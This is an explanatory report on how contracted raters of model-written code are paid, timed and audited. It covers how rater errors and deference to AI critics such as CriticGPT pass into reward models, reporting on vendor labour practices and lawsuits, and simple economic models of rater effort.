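# Pay, time limits and effort incentives of contracted raters judging model-written code

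## What does a contracted rater of model-written code do, and what does a critic add?

Companies that build large language models pay contractors to judge what the models write, including computer code. A contractor reads or runs a program that a model wrote in response to a request, then scores it or picks the better of two. The companies call these contractors annotators, trainers or labellers, and *rater* here means any of them. The companies use the ratings to test and train models.

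The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards outputs that human raters score highly. Raters have often been expected to apply someone else's judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it screened applicants for rating work partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. A rater of code often has a firmer basis for judgment than a researcher's taste, since a program may simply fail to do what the user asked, but the difficult part is noticing the failure.

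### From a rating to a reward

One request, from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), asks for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's answer, cut down to its working parts, comes to roughly this:

```python
def get_file_object(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise FileAccessError("not allowed")
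    return open(full)
```

Suppose a rater tests the function on three paths. It opens a file inside /safedir and raises an error for /etc/passwd. It also raises an error for /safedir/../etc/passwd, the usual trick for getting out of a directory, because `abspath` resolves the ".." before the comparison. All three results are correct, and the code is short and tidy. But `startswith` only compares characters, so the function also opens /safedir_backup/keys.txt, which begins with "/safedir" too. A rater who passes the function as correct has made a *false approval*.

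A laboratory cannot ask a person about every answer a model gives during training, so it fits a second model, the *reward model*, to the ratings it has. For comparisons between two answers A and B, the usual assumption is

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score that the reward model assigns. Fitting means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The laboratory then adjusts the language model so that its answers get high predicted scores. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe this sequence at OpenAI: sample some outputs, have contractors rate them, train a reward model on the ratings, optimise against it.

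Now let A be the function above and B a longer answer that does the check properly. If seven raters in ten overlook the fault and choose A because it is neater, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in A's favour. Ten times as many ratings from the same sort of rater would only make that estimate more precise. The reward model scores code that no rater has seen by generalising from code they have, so it can also score other functions too highly if they guard a directory in the same way. The language model is then rewarded for writing the bug. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also describes a second standard procedure, in which the laboratory drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, so the raters' mistake reaches it without that intermediate step.

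A single careless rating does very little damage. The damage comes mainly from errors that many raters share. Subtle bugs are likely to cause such errors, because different people tend to miss them for the same reason. The usual mathematics assumes that raters' labels follow the preference model. *How Humans Help LLMs* treats this assumption as an idealisation and examines how closely real raters meet it and how to motivate them to do so.

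### Who sees a bad rating

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how NVIDIA bought ratings of this kind. The vendor Scale AI found and managed the coding raters, who all needed work experience in software engineering. Three to five raters independently compared each pair of answers. They either chose one of six grades, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, or marked both as invalid, and they justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. For code, they also considered whether the program had enough comments and followed an established style. They could search the internet but could not use language models.

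NVIDIA then removed any pair that even one rater had marked as having no valid answer, kept the three closest ratings for each remaining pair, and discarded pairs where those three still differed by more than two points. Agreement on the remaining 8,857 coding comparisons is very high (a weighted kappa of about 0.90, where 1 is perfect), which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to this filtering. However, high agreement doesn't show that the ratings are correct. If five raters judged the /safedir function under this procedure, and four missed the fault and preferred the function about equally strongly, the filter would keep three of those four ratings and discard the rating from the person who noticed the fault.

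Commercial projects have a similar chain of rating and review but are less transparent. According to Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026), about 1,000 software engineers rated code for Anthropic through the vendor Snorkel AI. They picked a repository from a list, wrote a request, compared the code that two models returned and sent follow-up prompts. One task concerned a security fix in MLflow, an open-source machine-learning platform, and its instructions were to weigh correctness, security, reliability and maintainability. Submissions went through an approval layer at Snorkel, sometimes with several rounds of back-and-forth. The two contractors who spoke to the outlet did not know which model versions they were judging.

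Some raters never learn whose model they are training or what the project is for. This was true of a former journalist in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on people who train AI through the vendor Mercor. Her managers referred only to "the client", and other workers reviewed her finished work. Her tasks involved written prompts and model answers, not code, but bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes coders who work through the same kind of broker, on projects where the client can cut the time allowed for a task from one week to the next.

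A rater who approves the /safedir function will probably hear about the bug only if the vendor's auditor catches it, and the auditor sees the same plausible code. The laboratory receives the rater's preference. If the bug does harm, it harms a later user of the model, whom the rater will not meet, and the harm would be very hard to trace to one rating. DataAnnotation, another vendor, advertises code rating as work with "no on-call rotations", the shifts in which developers stand by to repair their own software when it breaks. The same advertisement tells applicants, perhaps correctly, that their corrections prevent bugs from reaching millions of users.

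### What tests judge, and what is left for people

Raters no longer have to judge whether code runs and gives the expected output, because a machine can check this, and laboratories now use such checks directly as rewards. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, builds training tasks from real changes to GitHub projects. It splits each change into the repair and the tests that came with it, and confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. It then rewards a model whose own repair passes the tests, without asking a rater to judge the repair.

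The same team writes that unit tests cover "only a thin layer of intent". The /safedir function, for example, would also have passed a test suite made of the three checks above. A test catches the faults its author thought of, and much of a good rater's value lies in thinking of the fourth check. In some training schemes, the human part begins after the tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes a method called Posterior-GRPO that counts preference scores (for readability, usefulness and the like) only once the code has run successfully, so any faults that remain are ones the tests missed.

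Code can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compares human and agent code by having an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, build the next change on top of each. In one example, both versions pass the tests for the first task, but the follow-up change works on the human's code and fails on the agent's. Complexity and length do not fully account for such differences, so a rater could easily miss them. Vendors still ask raters to judge maintainability. Claru's *Full-Stack Code Output Evaluator* (2026), a job advertisement, lists the rater's tasks as running the code, scoring it for correctness, security and maintainability, and documenting faults line by line.

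Unstated requirements are harder still. The Qwen Team points out that a project's requirements for a change may depend on old discussions, local conventions and its maintainers' expectations. People often cannot say what they want until they see something that violates it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), another survey, treats human judgements, such as code review, edits, acceptance and rejection, as evidence of what "developers or organizations value". Much of that evidence comes naturally from people who own the code, while a contractor who has just opened the repository has to guess what they value.

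People also still read the long records of agents' searches, edits and test runs. Turing, a vendor, recruits software practitioners to review these records and verify the solutions. But models are taking over some of this kind of work. The Qwen Team already uses models to judge the look and behaviour of web pages against a rubric, and an autonomous agent to evaluate long projects, because it considers expert human review faithful but impossible to scale. People then supply the labels that a company uses to check its automatic judges. When Qwen's judge assessed whether a task's tests matched its instructions, it reached F1 scores (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 75 to 81% against human labels, which leaves many errors for someone to catch.

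### The critic

OpenAI added a critic because ChatGPT's mistakes became subtler as it became more accurate, and the people comparing its answers found them harder to spot. A *critic* is a language model that lists faults in another model's answer for a rater to read, and the list is a *critique*. For the /safedir function, OpenAI's 2024 critic, CriticGPT, highlighted the `startswith` line, wrote that a similarly named directory or a symbolic link (an entry that points to a file or directory elsewhere) could defeat it, and proposed a check with `os.path.commonpath`. This gives the rater who had stopped after three tests a fourth that takes a minute to try.

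A rater should also test the suggested repair, because it closes only one of the two holes that CriticGPT's comment identifies. `commonpath` compares whole directory names, which deals with /safedir_backup. But neither `commonpath` nor `abspath` follows symbolic links, so a link inside /safedir that points to /etc would still get through. The comment does allow for "a more robust method", but a rater who then approves a rival answer because it uses `commonpath` has been led by the critic into a new false approval. Critics also report faults that do not exist, and OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes mislabel answers after reading about such faults.

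How the critique reaches the rater may also matter. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors who were writing critiques a form that already contained the critic's comments. The contractors could delete, edit or add to these comments, or keep them by doing nothing. Some raters use an AI critic of their own, so the laboratory buying the rating gets a model's opinion presented as a person's. A spokeswoman for Mercor said in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* that the company had caught contractors using AI to critique the AI.

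*Deference* means accepting the critic's view, including a report of no faults, without checking it. *Overreliance* means accepting that view when it is wrong. A rater who defers can still be right, and one who checks honestly can still overrely if a confident but wrong explanation persuades them. An experiment with known bugs can count wrong acceptances fairly easily, but it is much harder to tell whether the rater checked first. Overreliance can lead a rater to reject good code because the critic invented a fault, or to approve bad code because the critic listed none.

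Raters are often sensible to defer to the critic. Suppose the critic's claims of a certain kind are right with probability p, and the rater's own verdict after checking is right with probability q. If p is larger than q, a rater who replaces the critic's view with her own spends time making the rating worse on average. p may well be larger when the rater has never used the Python library involved. If q is larger and the check is quick, as with the directory name above, skipping it is hard to justify. But p varies with the kind of fault, and a rater who seldom learns how past ratings turned out has no good way to estimate it.

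The laboratory's interest differs from the rater's here. Deferring to the critic can give the best available answer on a single task, but the laboratory already has the critic's opinion. If the rater only repeats it, the laboratory gains nothing from paying the rater and may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

*Satisficing* means giving an answer that will pass instead of working to find the best one. Without a critic, a satisficing rater stops after the three tests. With one, the easiest passable answer may be to leave the pre-filled comments unchanged. How common this is among code raters is unclear. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that rating data contain many responses with no real opinion behind them. They found that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of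 prompts. Those ratings were judgements about values, on which a rater may have no settled view, whereas the /safedir function has a fault regardless of anyone's opinion. Inconsistency also has causes other than saving effort.

Programmers who use AI tools also accept wrong code and wrong advice, and researchers have studied them more closely than they have studied contracted raters. It is unclear whether findings about programmers who trust AI tools too much apply to people paid by the task to judge code. Raters might do worse because they will never have to maintain the code, and under a fixed fee every extra minute of checking lowers their hourly earnings. But they might also do better, since judging is their whole job, an auditor may review their work, and they have no deadline for a feature of their own. No published experiment seems to have varied the pay of code raters who had a critic,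 so for now the evidence has to come from studies that cover only part of the question.

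## How are raters paid, timed and checked?

Advertisements for AI training work do not always state what the vendor pays for. Babel Audio listed English-language voice work at $50 an hour but paid $4.20 per call, according to Breaking Even This Week, a newsletter that follows such vendors. At that rate, a worker must finish a call about every five minutes to earn $50 in an hour, and earns nothing between calls. Voice work has little in common with judging code, but coding jobs also appear in listings that mix hourly and per-task pay. OpenTrain AI's *Remote AI training and data labeling jobs in the Philippines* offers "hourly / per-task pay" across 265 roles, one of which involves writing backend programming tasks and evaluating the code that AI systems produce.

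### What one more minute costs

Suppose a vendor expects a rating of the /safedir function to take 30 minutes and values a rater's hour at $50, so the task is worth $25. After 30 minutes the rater has run her three tests, and a fourth would take one more minute. If another task is waiting, she could earn about 83 cents by spending that minute on it instead. These figures are invented, but the differences between the schemes don't depend on them.

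| Scheme | What the 31st minute brings in | What the rater gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $25 per task | Nothing | 83 cents from the next task |
| $50 an hour, no cap | 83 cents | Nothing |
| $50 an hour, for at most 30 minutes a task | Nothing | 83 cents from the next task |
| $50 an hour, but no pay at all for a task that runs over 30 minutes | Nothing | The $25 for this task, and 83 cents from the next |
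| $50 an hour, with a quota of 16 tasks in eight hours | 83 cents | Nothing if she is ahead of the quota; otherwise, some risk of losing the work |
| $25 per task, with a bonus for accuracy | A better chance of the bonus | 83 cents from the next task |

With either a fixed fee per task or hourly pay capped at 30 minutes, a rater earns nothing extra after the 30th minute, but the incentives before then differ. A rater who finishes a $25 fixed-fee task in 20 minutes earns $75 an hour. Under the cap, she receives only 20 minutes' pay, so she has no financial reason to hurry until the cap is close. Under plain hourly pay, she loses no money by spending longer on checking. The vendor pays for that time and any time she spends doing nothing, so it has a reason to add a target time or monitor her screen.

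Bianet describes something close to the version in which an overrun cancels the whole payment. Victoria (not her real name), a freelance communications specialist, worked for a little over two months on a project for a leading AI laboratory, though not on code. Soon after she started, the client sharply reduced the time for each task, and tasks that ran over earned no pay. The report doesn't make it entirely clear whether she lost the payment for the whole task or only for the extra minutes. If only the extra minutes are unpaid, a rater who notices a possible problem in the 29th minute would lose just a dollar or two by looking into it, but if the whole payment is at risk, the sensible thing is to submit what she has.

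Under quotas, raters risk losing future work as well as pay for the current task. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a feature in The Verge, including Chris, who used to draft episodes for an unscripted television show and then took jobs through Mercor. Chris described managers who threatened to remove people for working too slowly. He said colleagues sometimes admitted in the group chat to exceeding the target time on a difficult task and were gone the next day. He presumably couldn't see why each person had left, but he became worried enough about his own place to change how he worked.

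A target time that managers enforce in this way amounts to a quota, even if nobody states a number of tasks per shift. Running a minute over can also cost a rater far more than she earns in that minute. If she expects to earn another $5,000 from a project, and the overrun raises her chance of removal by one percentage point, it costs her $50 on average, or sixty times her pay for that minute. She doesn't know the true percentage, and could easily overestimate it after a few other raters suddenly disappear.

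Accuracy bonuses could encourage raters to take more time. With a $10 bonus for an accurate rating, a minute that raises the chance of being right by ten percentage points is worth a dollar, slightly more than the 83 cents it costs. This only works if the vendor can tell which ratings are accurate. The bonus that Dzieza describes at Mercor is several hundred dollars for referring a new recruit, and is unrelated to accuracy.

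All of these sums hold only if another task is waiting, and often there isn't one. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 US data workers, carried out by union organisers with the group TechEquity. About two-thirds of them spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. A rater on a fixed fee loses no earnings by checking for another minute when the queue is empty, so a shortage of work might make ratings more careful.

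But the shortage can also have the opposite effect if many raters share one pool of tasks. Victoria's project tripled its workforce while she was there, and new tasks disappeared within seconds. Her billed hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three in her last two weeks. Workers on one of the Mercor projects in Dzieza's feature dropped everything when a batch arrived and raced through it before it ran out. A rater who spends another minute on the current task may lose the next one. None of these projects involved code, and a shared pool may be less common where the vendor needs people with scarcer skills.

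### What coding work pays

Advertised rates for technical work vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares 18 platforms that were advertising software and IT roles on 4 December 2026. The median rate was $110 an hour at the highest-paying platform, IXO, and $30 at the lowest-paying, Rise Data Labs. At those rates, an extra unpaid minute costs a rater $1.83 or 50 cents if she could have spent it on another paid task. Software and IT roles include more than judging code, and some of the gap may come from platforms hiring in different countries. Breaking Even This Week gives a range of $20 to $45 an hour for Mindrift, another vendor, without separating coding from other work. Even $20 an hour is above the median of $15 that workers reported in the union's survey, which was not specifically about code.

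Unpaid waiting can also reduce raters' hourly earnings below the advertised rate. The Pulitzer Center (2025) counted more than 5,770 job advertisements from Mindrift between mid-March and mid-July 2025, and reported that they did not disclose that work was not guaranteed. Many workers waited weeks or months after joining for their first task. Shorter waits also reduce earnings. A rater who works 20 hours at $50 an hour and spends another eight waiting without pay earns about $36 an hour overall.

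A rater's location and credentials can matter more than the pay scheme. Scale AI's platform Outlier advertised up to $180 an hour to doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to an essay in Rest of World by Yale researcher Julián Posada. Cook's summary of the essay, *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, treats the two as the same work. That seems too strong, because the doctors design complicated heart cases and check medical reports, which a Tagalog speaker without medical training could not do. Posada's main argument still holds. In Infobae's account of the essay, he says that a better credential raises the advertised rate but leaves the platform in control of pay and conditions.

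### Less time, lower rates

Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that over the life of a project the demands grew, the time for each task shrank and the pay fell. A retail specialist had to write requests that a model would fail at, using dashboards for managing stock. Her target time fell from eight hours a task to five, then to three and a half. The former journalist moved to a project much like one she had enjoyed, but now she also had to find requests the model would fail at, in the same time and for $8 an hour less.

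Sometimes pay fell because a project closed and reopened. A graphic designer was earning $21 an hour through Mercor for tagging Instagram videos for Meta. In early November 2025, Mercor announced that the project was ending and removed thousands of people from its chat system. It then invited them to a new project, which was the same work at $16 an hour. None of these people was judging code, and a journalist looking for problems will probably hear from more unhappy workers than contented ones. However, the pattern has a plausible cause that would also apply to code.

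Dzieza's explanation starts with the contract between the vendor and the laboratory, for which the vendor estimates what a batch of data will cost. The laboratory tries the first batch, sees how it affects the model, and asks for something slightly different. If the new instructions make each task take longer, the vendor's estimate becomes too low, so it cuts the rate or presses workers to go faster even though the task has become harder. The same could happen on a code project if a laboratory that had been asking raters whether a program works began asking whether it was secure and maintainable too.

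In the union's survey of 160 workers, more than half of those given an "average estimated time" for each task felt that it was often too short to complete the task accurately. The survey also found that 87% of respondents regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, so some may run short of time because they have to learn the task while doing it. The respondents were describing work they did themselves, but the union has an interest in such results, and the sample is too small to show how common the problem is across the industry. One rater the union interviewed assesses search quality for Google products.

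Some workers respond to short time allowances by working unpaid. Chris turned off the time-tracking software while he read instructions so that he would appear faster, and if he went over the target, he stopped the clock and kept working without pay. The vendor's records therefore made him look quick and gave no sign that the target was too short. Researchers or anyone else who used such records to measure effort would underestimate it for the most conscientious workers.

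The retail specialist also turned off the tracker, but she did it to ask Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request that a model could not answer. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, to make it sound more human. A worker who runs out of time can rush the thinking or leave it to a chatbot. Code raters who use their own AI critic may sometimes do so for the same reason.

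### Monitoring, withheld pay and closed accounts

The tracker in both these cases was Insightful, which Mercor contractors install on their computers. It recorded Chris's working time to the second and prompted him to confirm he was working if he didn't type for a few minutes. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. Companies say they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop people from using AI, since they are selling human expertise. The retail specialist's case suggests that the worry about AI use is reasonable, although the software didn't stop her.

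Monitoring of this kind is poorly suited to code rating. A rater can type almost continuously while running the three obvious tests on the /safedir function, but to find the fault she may have to stop and think about what `startswith` compares, or read the documentation for `abspath`. If the software records only typing, the most useful part of her work is the most likely to look like idleness. There seems to be no public evidence on how often vendors deduct pay from code raters for this reason.

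Vendors can also withhold pay after the work is finished. Outlier's terms, as Cook quotes them, let it hold payments while it investigates a task, and keep "some or all amounts accrued" if it decides there was a violation. The terms also let it close an account "immediately without prior notice for any reason". Posada found the same provisions in the 2021 terms of Remotasks, an older Scale AI platform. When Remotasks left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024, Scale AI said it had given workers three weeks' notice. It later acknowledged that the Kenyan workers never received the notice, and blamed operational errors.

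The threat of losing pay could make raters more careful if they knew that a missed bug might trigger the loss, but workers often don't know what does. DataAnnotation, a Surge AI platform that advertises coding work, regularly drops people without telling them, according to Dzieza. They log in and find no tasks. One man who had been training voice models wondered whether he had worked too many hours or whether his quality had slipped, and never found out. A code rater in his position might conclude that she should check more carefully, that she should work faster, or that care makes no difference. Victoria's colleagues worried that a single poorly rated task could end their work, and team leaders rarely answered when they asked about changes to the guidelines.

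### Two lawsuits, and what workers like about the job

Workers have challenged some of these practices in court, where the central question is usually whether the vendor should have treated them as employees. Independent contractors have no right to overtime pay, paid breaks or pay for time spent waiting. Employers in the United States generally have to pay hourly staff for all the time they work, so the classification partly determines whether raters are paid when a task runs past its time limit.

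In *McKinney v. Scale AI*, before the Superior Court in San Francisco, Scale AI, its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem, the company HireArt and several executives have agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses. According to Bianet, the complaints also include unpaid time in queues and invasive screen monitoring. The defendants deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. The court gave the settlement preliminary approval and set a final hearing for 30 October 2026, but according to Infobae the judge had not ruled by 17 November. Up to about $4.2 million would go to the lawyers, leaving the workers roughly $8.3 million before other costs. The settlement would not establish whether the workers were employees.

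*White v. Mercor*, in Texas, is at an earlier stage. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor misclassified lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors while setting their rates, controlling their hours and watching their screens through Insightful, and that it deducted hours before paying them. Mercor asked for the dispute to go to individual arbitration, which would prevent the workers from suing as a group. The court issued an order on the motions for arbitration and dismissal on 12 November 2026, but its text was still unpublished four days later. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which are not parties to the case. When Dzieza asked about workers' complaints more generally, a Mercor spokeswoman said that many came from people who expected a full-time job rather than project work that could stop at any time.

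Other vendors face similar claims. Bianet reports a proposed class action against Surge AI, and *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) describes one on behalf of thousands of college students and others who trained AI for a recruiting company. These are allegations, and the vendors' records might contradict them on how much control the vendors exercised.

Some people like the work. One woman Posada interviewed had to stay at home during the pandemic because of a health condition, and the platform was her only source of income. The union's report is mostly critical, but it has a section on how workers value flexible and accessible work. Victoria enjoyed watching her earnings rise in real time before the conditions changed, and the former journalist had fun with the models on her first project. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

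Mercor says that its contractors "choose when and how much to work". But in *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay about training AI, a team leader tells the writer in a midnight message not to rely on the work or expect anything from it. Some workers would accept less money for more stability. Bianet spoke to a consultant for Yandex, which pays experts much less than Mercor or Outlier but has a reputation for steadier projects and better human leadership. He had spent two years on a team of 30 people who trusted their leaders, until they all learned by email that the project was over.

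### How much of the work gets a second look

None of the schemes so far pays a rater for being right unless somebody checks the work. The best figure for how much gets checked on a code project comes from the development of CriticGPT, where the median contractor had 14% of their comparison tasks reviewed by a more experienced person. In these tasks, contractors compared several critiques of the same program.

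If the reviewers picked tasks at random and noticed half of the mistakes in them, a contractor's mistake would have about a 7% chance of being found. The chance may well have been higher for the comparisons, because the contractors usually had a written description of the bug, and a reviewer with the same description could quickly see whether a critique had caught it. The auditor of an ordinary code rating has no such description, so a proper check could take as long as the original rating, which is one reason why checking every rating is expensive.

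It is still worth having a second person check a rater's work. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors typically scored critiques they had written themselves higher than other people did on re-rating. For the evaluation, the team made sure that nobody rated their own work. Raters asked to check their own finished tasks would therefore probably miss a lot, even if they took the request seriously.

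McAleese and colleagues also describe the contractors who wrote critiques. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes over each critique. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task. This description doesn't include how OpenAI or its vendor paid them, which papers about rated code usually leave out.

The omission makes the other numbers hard to interpret. If the contractors were paid a fixed fee, spending fifty minutes was probably conscientious, because every extra minute reduced what they earned per hour. If they were paid by the hour with no cap, they lost nothing by taking their time, so the figure is much weaker evidence of careful work. If their paid time was capped at an hour, some might have stopped because it was running out.

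The right to decline raises the same problem. The contractors declined only 4% of tasks, typically because the text was not in English or the task was broken. Yet they sometimes lacked knowledge that a task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. Perhaps they didn't realise this, but a contractor on a fixed fee also has a financial reason to rate a program she doesn't understand, because if she declined, she wouldn't be paid for the time she had already spent reading it.

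## What should pay and time caps do to effort, in theory?

A rater who has read a program once must decide how much longer to look for bugs. Each further minute takes effort, but it might reveal a bug that an auditor would otherwise hold against her. A small model shows how pay, time limits and a critic affect that decision. Its numbers are illustrative, except for the 14% chance of an audit, which comes from OpenAI's work on CriticGPT.

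### When to stop looking

Let q be the chance that a program has a bug, and suppose that a rater who checks a buggy program for t minutes finds the bug with probability 1 − e^(−kt). This means that if the rater hasn't found the bug yet, each further minute has the same chance of finding it. If k is 0.05, the rater finds 39% of bugs in the first ten minutes and another 24% in the next ten.

A minute is worth c to the rater. With probability a, an auditor looks at her rating and notices any bug she missed, and she then loses F, in withheld pay or future work. A critic finds a share s of the bugs, and for now the rater accepts everything it reports. Her expected cost is

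ct + aFq(1 − s)e^(−kt)

where the first part is the value of her time and the second is the expected penalty. Another minute is worthwhile as long as it cuts the expected penalty by more than c, so she stops at

t* = (1/k) ln(aFq(1 − s)k / c)

or does no checking beyond the first read if that number is negative. The table takes q = 0.4, k = 0.05, a = 0.14 and c = $0.667, which is $40 an hour. The critic finds 60% of the bugs.

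| Penalty F | Checking alone | Bugs found alone | Checking with the critic | Bugs found with the critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | None | 0% | None | 60% |
| $500 | 15 minutes | 52% | None | 60% |
| $1,000 | 29 minutes | 76% | 10 minutes | 76% |

In the bottom row, the critic saves the rater 18 minutes but doesn't change her accuracy. She stops once the chance that the program still contains an unfound bug has fallen to c/(aFk), here 9.5%, because below that level she would lose more than she gained from another minute. That threshold doesn't depend on q or s. The critic lowers the chance of an unfound bug before she starts, so she reaches the same threshold sooner.

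With a $500 penalty and no critic, she would have stopped checking after finding 52% of the bugs. The critic already finds 60%, so she doesn't check at all. If she still checked for 15 minutes, she and the critic would find 81% between them. If the critic found only 30%, she would check for about eight minutes, and the total would again be 52%.

A time cap changes this result. Suppose F is $1,000 and the vendor allows ten minutes. Without the critic, the rater wanted to spend 29 minutes, so the cap stops her when she has found 39% of bugs. With the critic, she wanted only about ten minutes, so the cap barely affects her and she still finds 76%. The critic therefore nearly doubles the share of bugs she finds under the cap but adds nothing without it. An experiment comparing raters with and without a critic could produce either result, depending on how much time they are given.

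The penalties in the table are also very large. With a $1,000 penalty, a rater who never checked would expect to lose $56 on every task, which is probably more than her fee, and one who checked for 29 minutes would still expect to lose $13. Checking only becomes worthwhile when F is above about $238 without a critic, or $595 with one. A vendor that only withholds the fee for a bad rating is probably in the top row of the table.

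### How the pay scheme enters

The formula leaves out the fee for the current task because the rater gets it whether or not she checks. The pay scheme affects checking mostly by changing c. When the queue is empty or hourly pay has no cap, c drops to just the tedium of checking. If that tedium is as bad for her as losing ten cents a minute, a $100 penalty is enough to make her check for 21 minutes, whereas in the table she doesn't check at all. A quota raises c when she falls behind. If c rises to $2 a minute, the rater facing a $1,000 penalty checks for seven minutes instead of 29.

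Higher pay can increase or reduce checking. If the penalty F is a fixed deduction of $1,000, a raise from $40 to $50 an hour makes the next task more attractive and cuts checking from 29 minutes to 24. But suppose the penalty is losing 100 hours of work, and the rater could earn $30 an hour elsewhere. Losing the job would then leave her $1,000 worse off at $40 an hour and $2,000 worse off at $50, so the raise increases checking from 29 minutes to 38. It has this effect only if she believes that raters are removed for missing bugs rather than for being slow.

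### Whether to check what the critic reports

Say that checking one of the critic's claims takes m minutes and settles the matter, that the claim is false with probability h, and that passing on a false claim costs the rater G if an auditor sees it. Checking pays only if

aGh > cm

If m is six minutes and G is $100, the rater checks a claim only if it has more than about a 29% chance of being false. Suppose one claim in three is false. The rater checks them all and passes on none of the false ones. The laboratory then improves the critic so that only one claim in four is false, and she stops checking. A quarter of the claims she passes on are now wrong, so improving the critic has made the ratings less accurate. A much better critic would prevent most of these errors.

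Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a more general rule that allows for people who may still be wrong after working through a problem. A person accepts the AI's answer if

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − λ/(γ + β)

where λ is the cost of the effort, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. Put λ at $4 and the combined stakes at $14, as in the example above. A rater who would be right 90% of the time after checking should accept the critic's answer as long as it is right at least 61% of the time. She isn't confused about the critic's reliability. She knows that her own answer would be better, and it isn't worth $4 to her to produce it.

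Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for correct answers that people reach independently. In this example, a bonus of $4.44 would remove the bias. To pay it, however, the company has to know who worked independently. In their set-up, people openly choose between accepting the AI's answer and solving the problem themselves, whereas a code rater's verdict looks the same either way.

The form of the critique could also affect effort, for a related reason. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises a 2020 model by Athey and colleagues in which workers put less effort into learning about a decision if their employer gives an AI the authority to make it. A code rater formally keeps that authority, but giving her a pre-filled list of faults that counts unless she changes it is fairly close to giving the authority to the AI.

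### Very good critics

As the critic improves, a vendor has to raise the penalty, F, to keep the rater checking at all. In the model, for the rater to check for ten minutes, F has to be about $393 with no critic, about $981 with a critic that finds 60% of bugs, and about $39,000 with one that finds 99%.

No vendor could collect that sum from a contractor. A vendor could instead offer it as a bonus for each audited rating that was right, but nearly all would be right, so it would pay about $5,500 per task on average. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, workers can submit an AI's answer unchanged or make an effort to correct it, and the employer sees only whether the final answers are right. If the AI errs with probability p, simple rewards for accuracy must grow at least in proportion to 1/p to keep effort above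 any given level.

Yin and colleagues show that under any rule based only on accuracy, including more elaborate schemes such as bonuses for overall accuracy, the required payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero. The minimum they prove rises much more slowly, though, with log(1/p) if the worker is indifferent to risk. The result depends on workers knowing p and caring only about money and effort, and real raters are unlikely to know a critic's error rate so precisely.

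Bastani and Cachon had described a simpler version of the paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that a company might rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. They also favour AI whose strengths and weaknesses people can predict, and the rater model shows why. With a $500 penalty, the rater does no checking if the critic finds 60% of every kind of bug. If it instead finds 90% in half of the programs and 30% in the other half, and she knows which half is which, she skips the first half and checks the second for about eight minutes. She and the critic then find 71% of the bugs together, although the critic still finds 60% on average.

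Yin and colleagues' solution is for the employer to plant errors in the AI's answers on a small, random share of tasks and pay a bonus to workers who correct them. For code, the vendor could take a program with a known bug and delete the mention of that bug from the critique. If it did this in 5% of tasks, a bonus of about $440 would be enough to motivate ten minutes of checking on every task, at an average cost of about $9 per task. That cost stays the same as the critic improves, because the reward depends on how often the vendor plants errors, not on how often the critic makes them. But the scheme fails if raters can recognise the planted errors.

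### Paying for what a vendor can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what an employer should do when it can measure one part of a job but not another. In one of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and the job is worthless if he takes none. They show that the best contract is then a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

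The argument assumes that people willingly do a certain amount of work without any incentive. On a fixed wage, the builder does that amount and divides it as the owner asks, because he gains nothing from favouring one part of the job. Any bonus for speed would make him put all his effort into speed. A vendor can count a rater's finished tasks exactly but can observe her care only through occasional audits. Per-task pay therefore draws effort toward speed and away from the care that the laboratory most needs from a person. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality closely as well.

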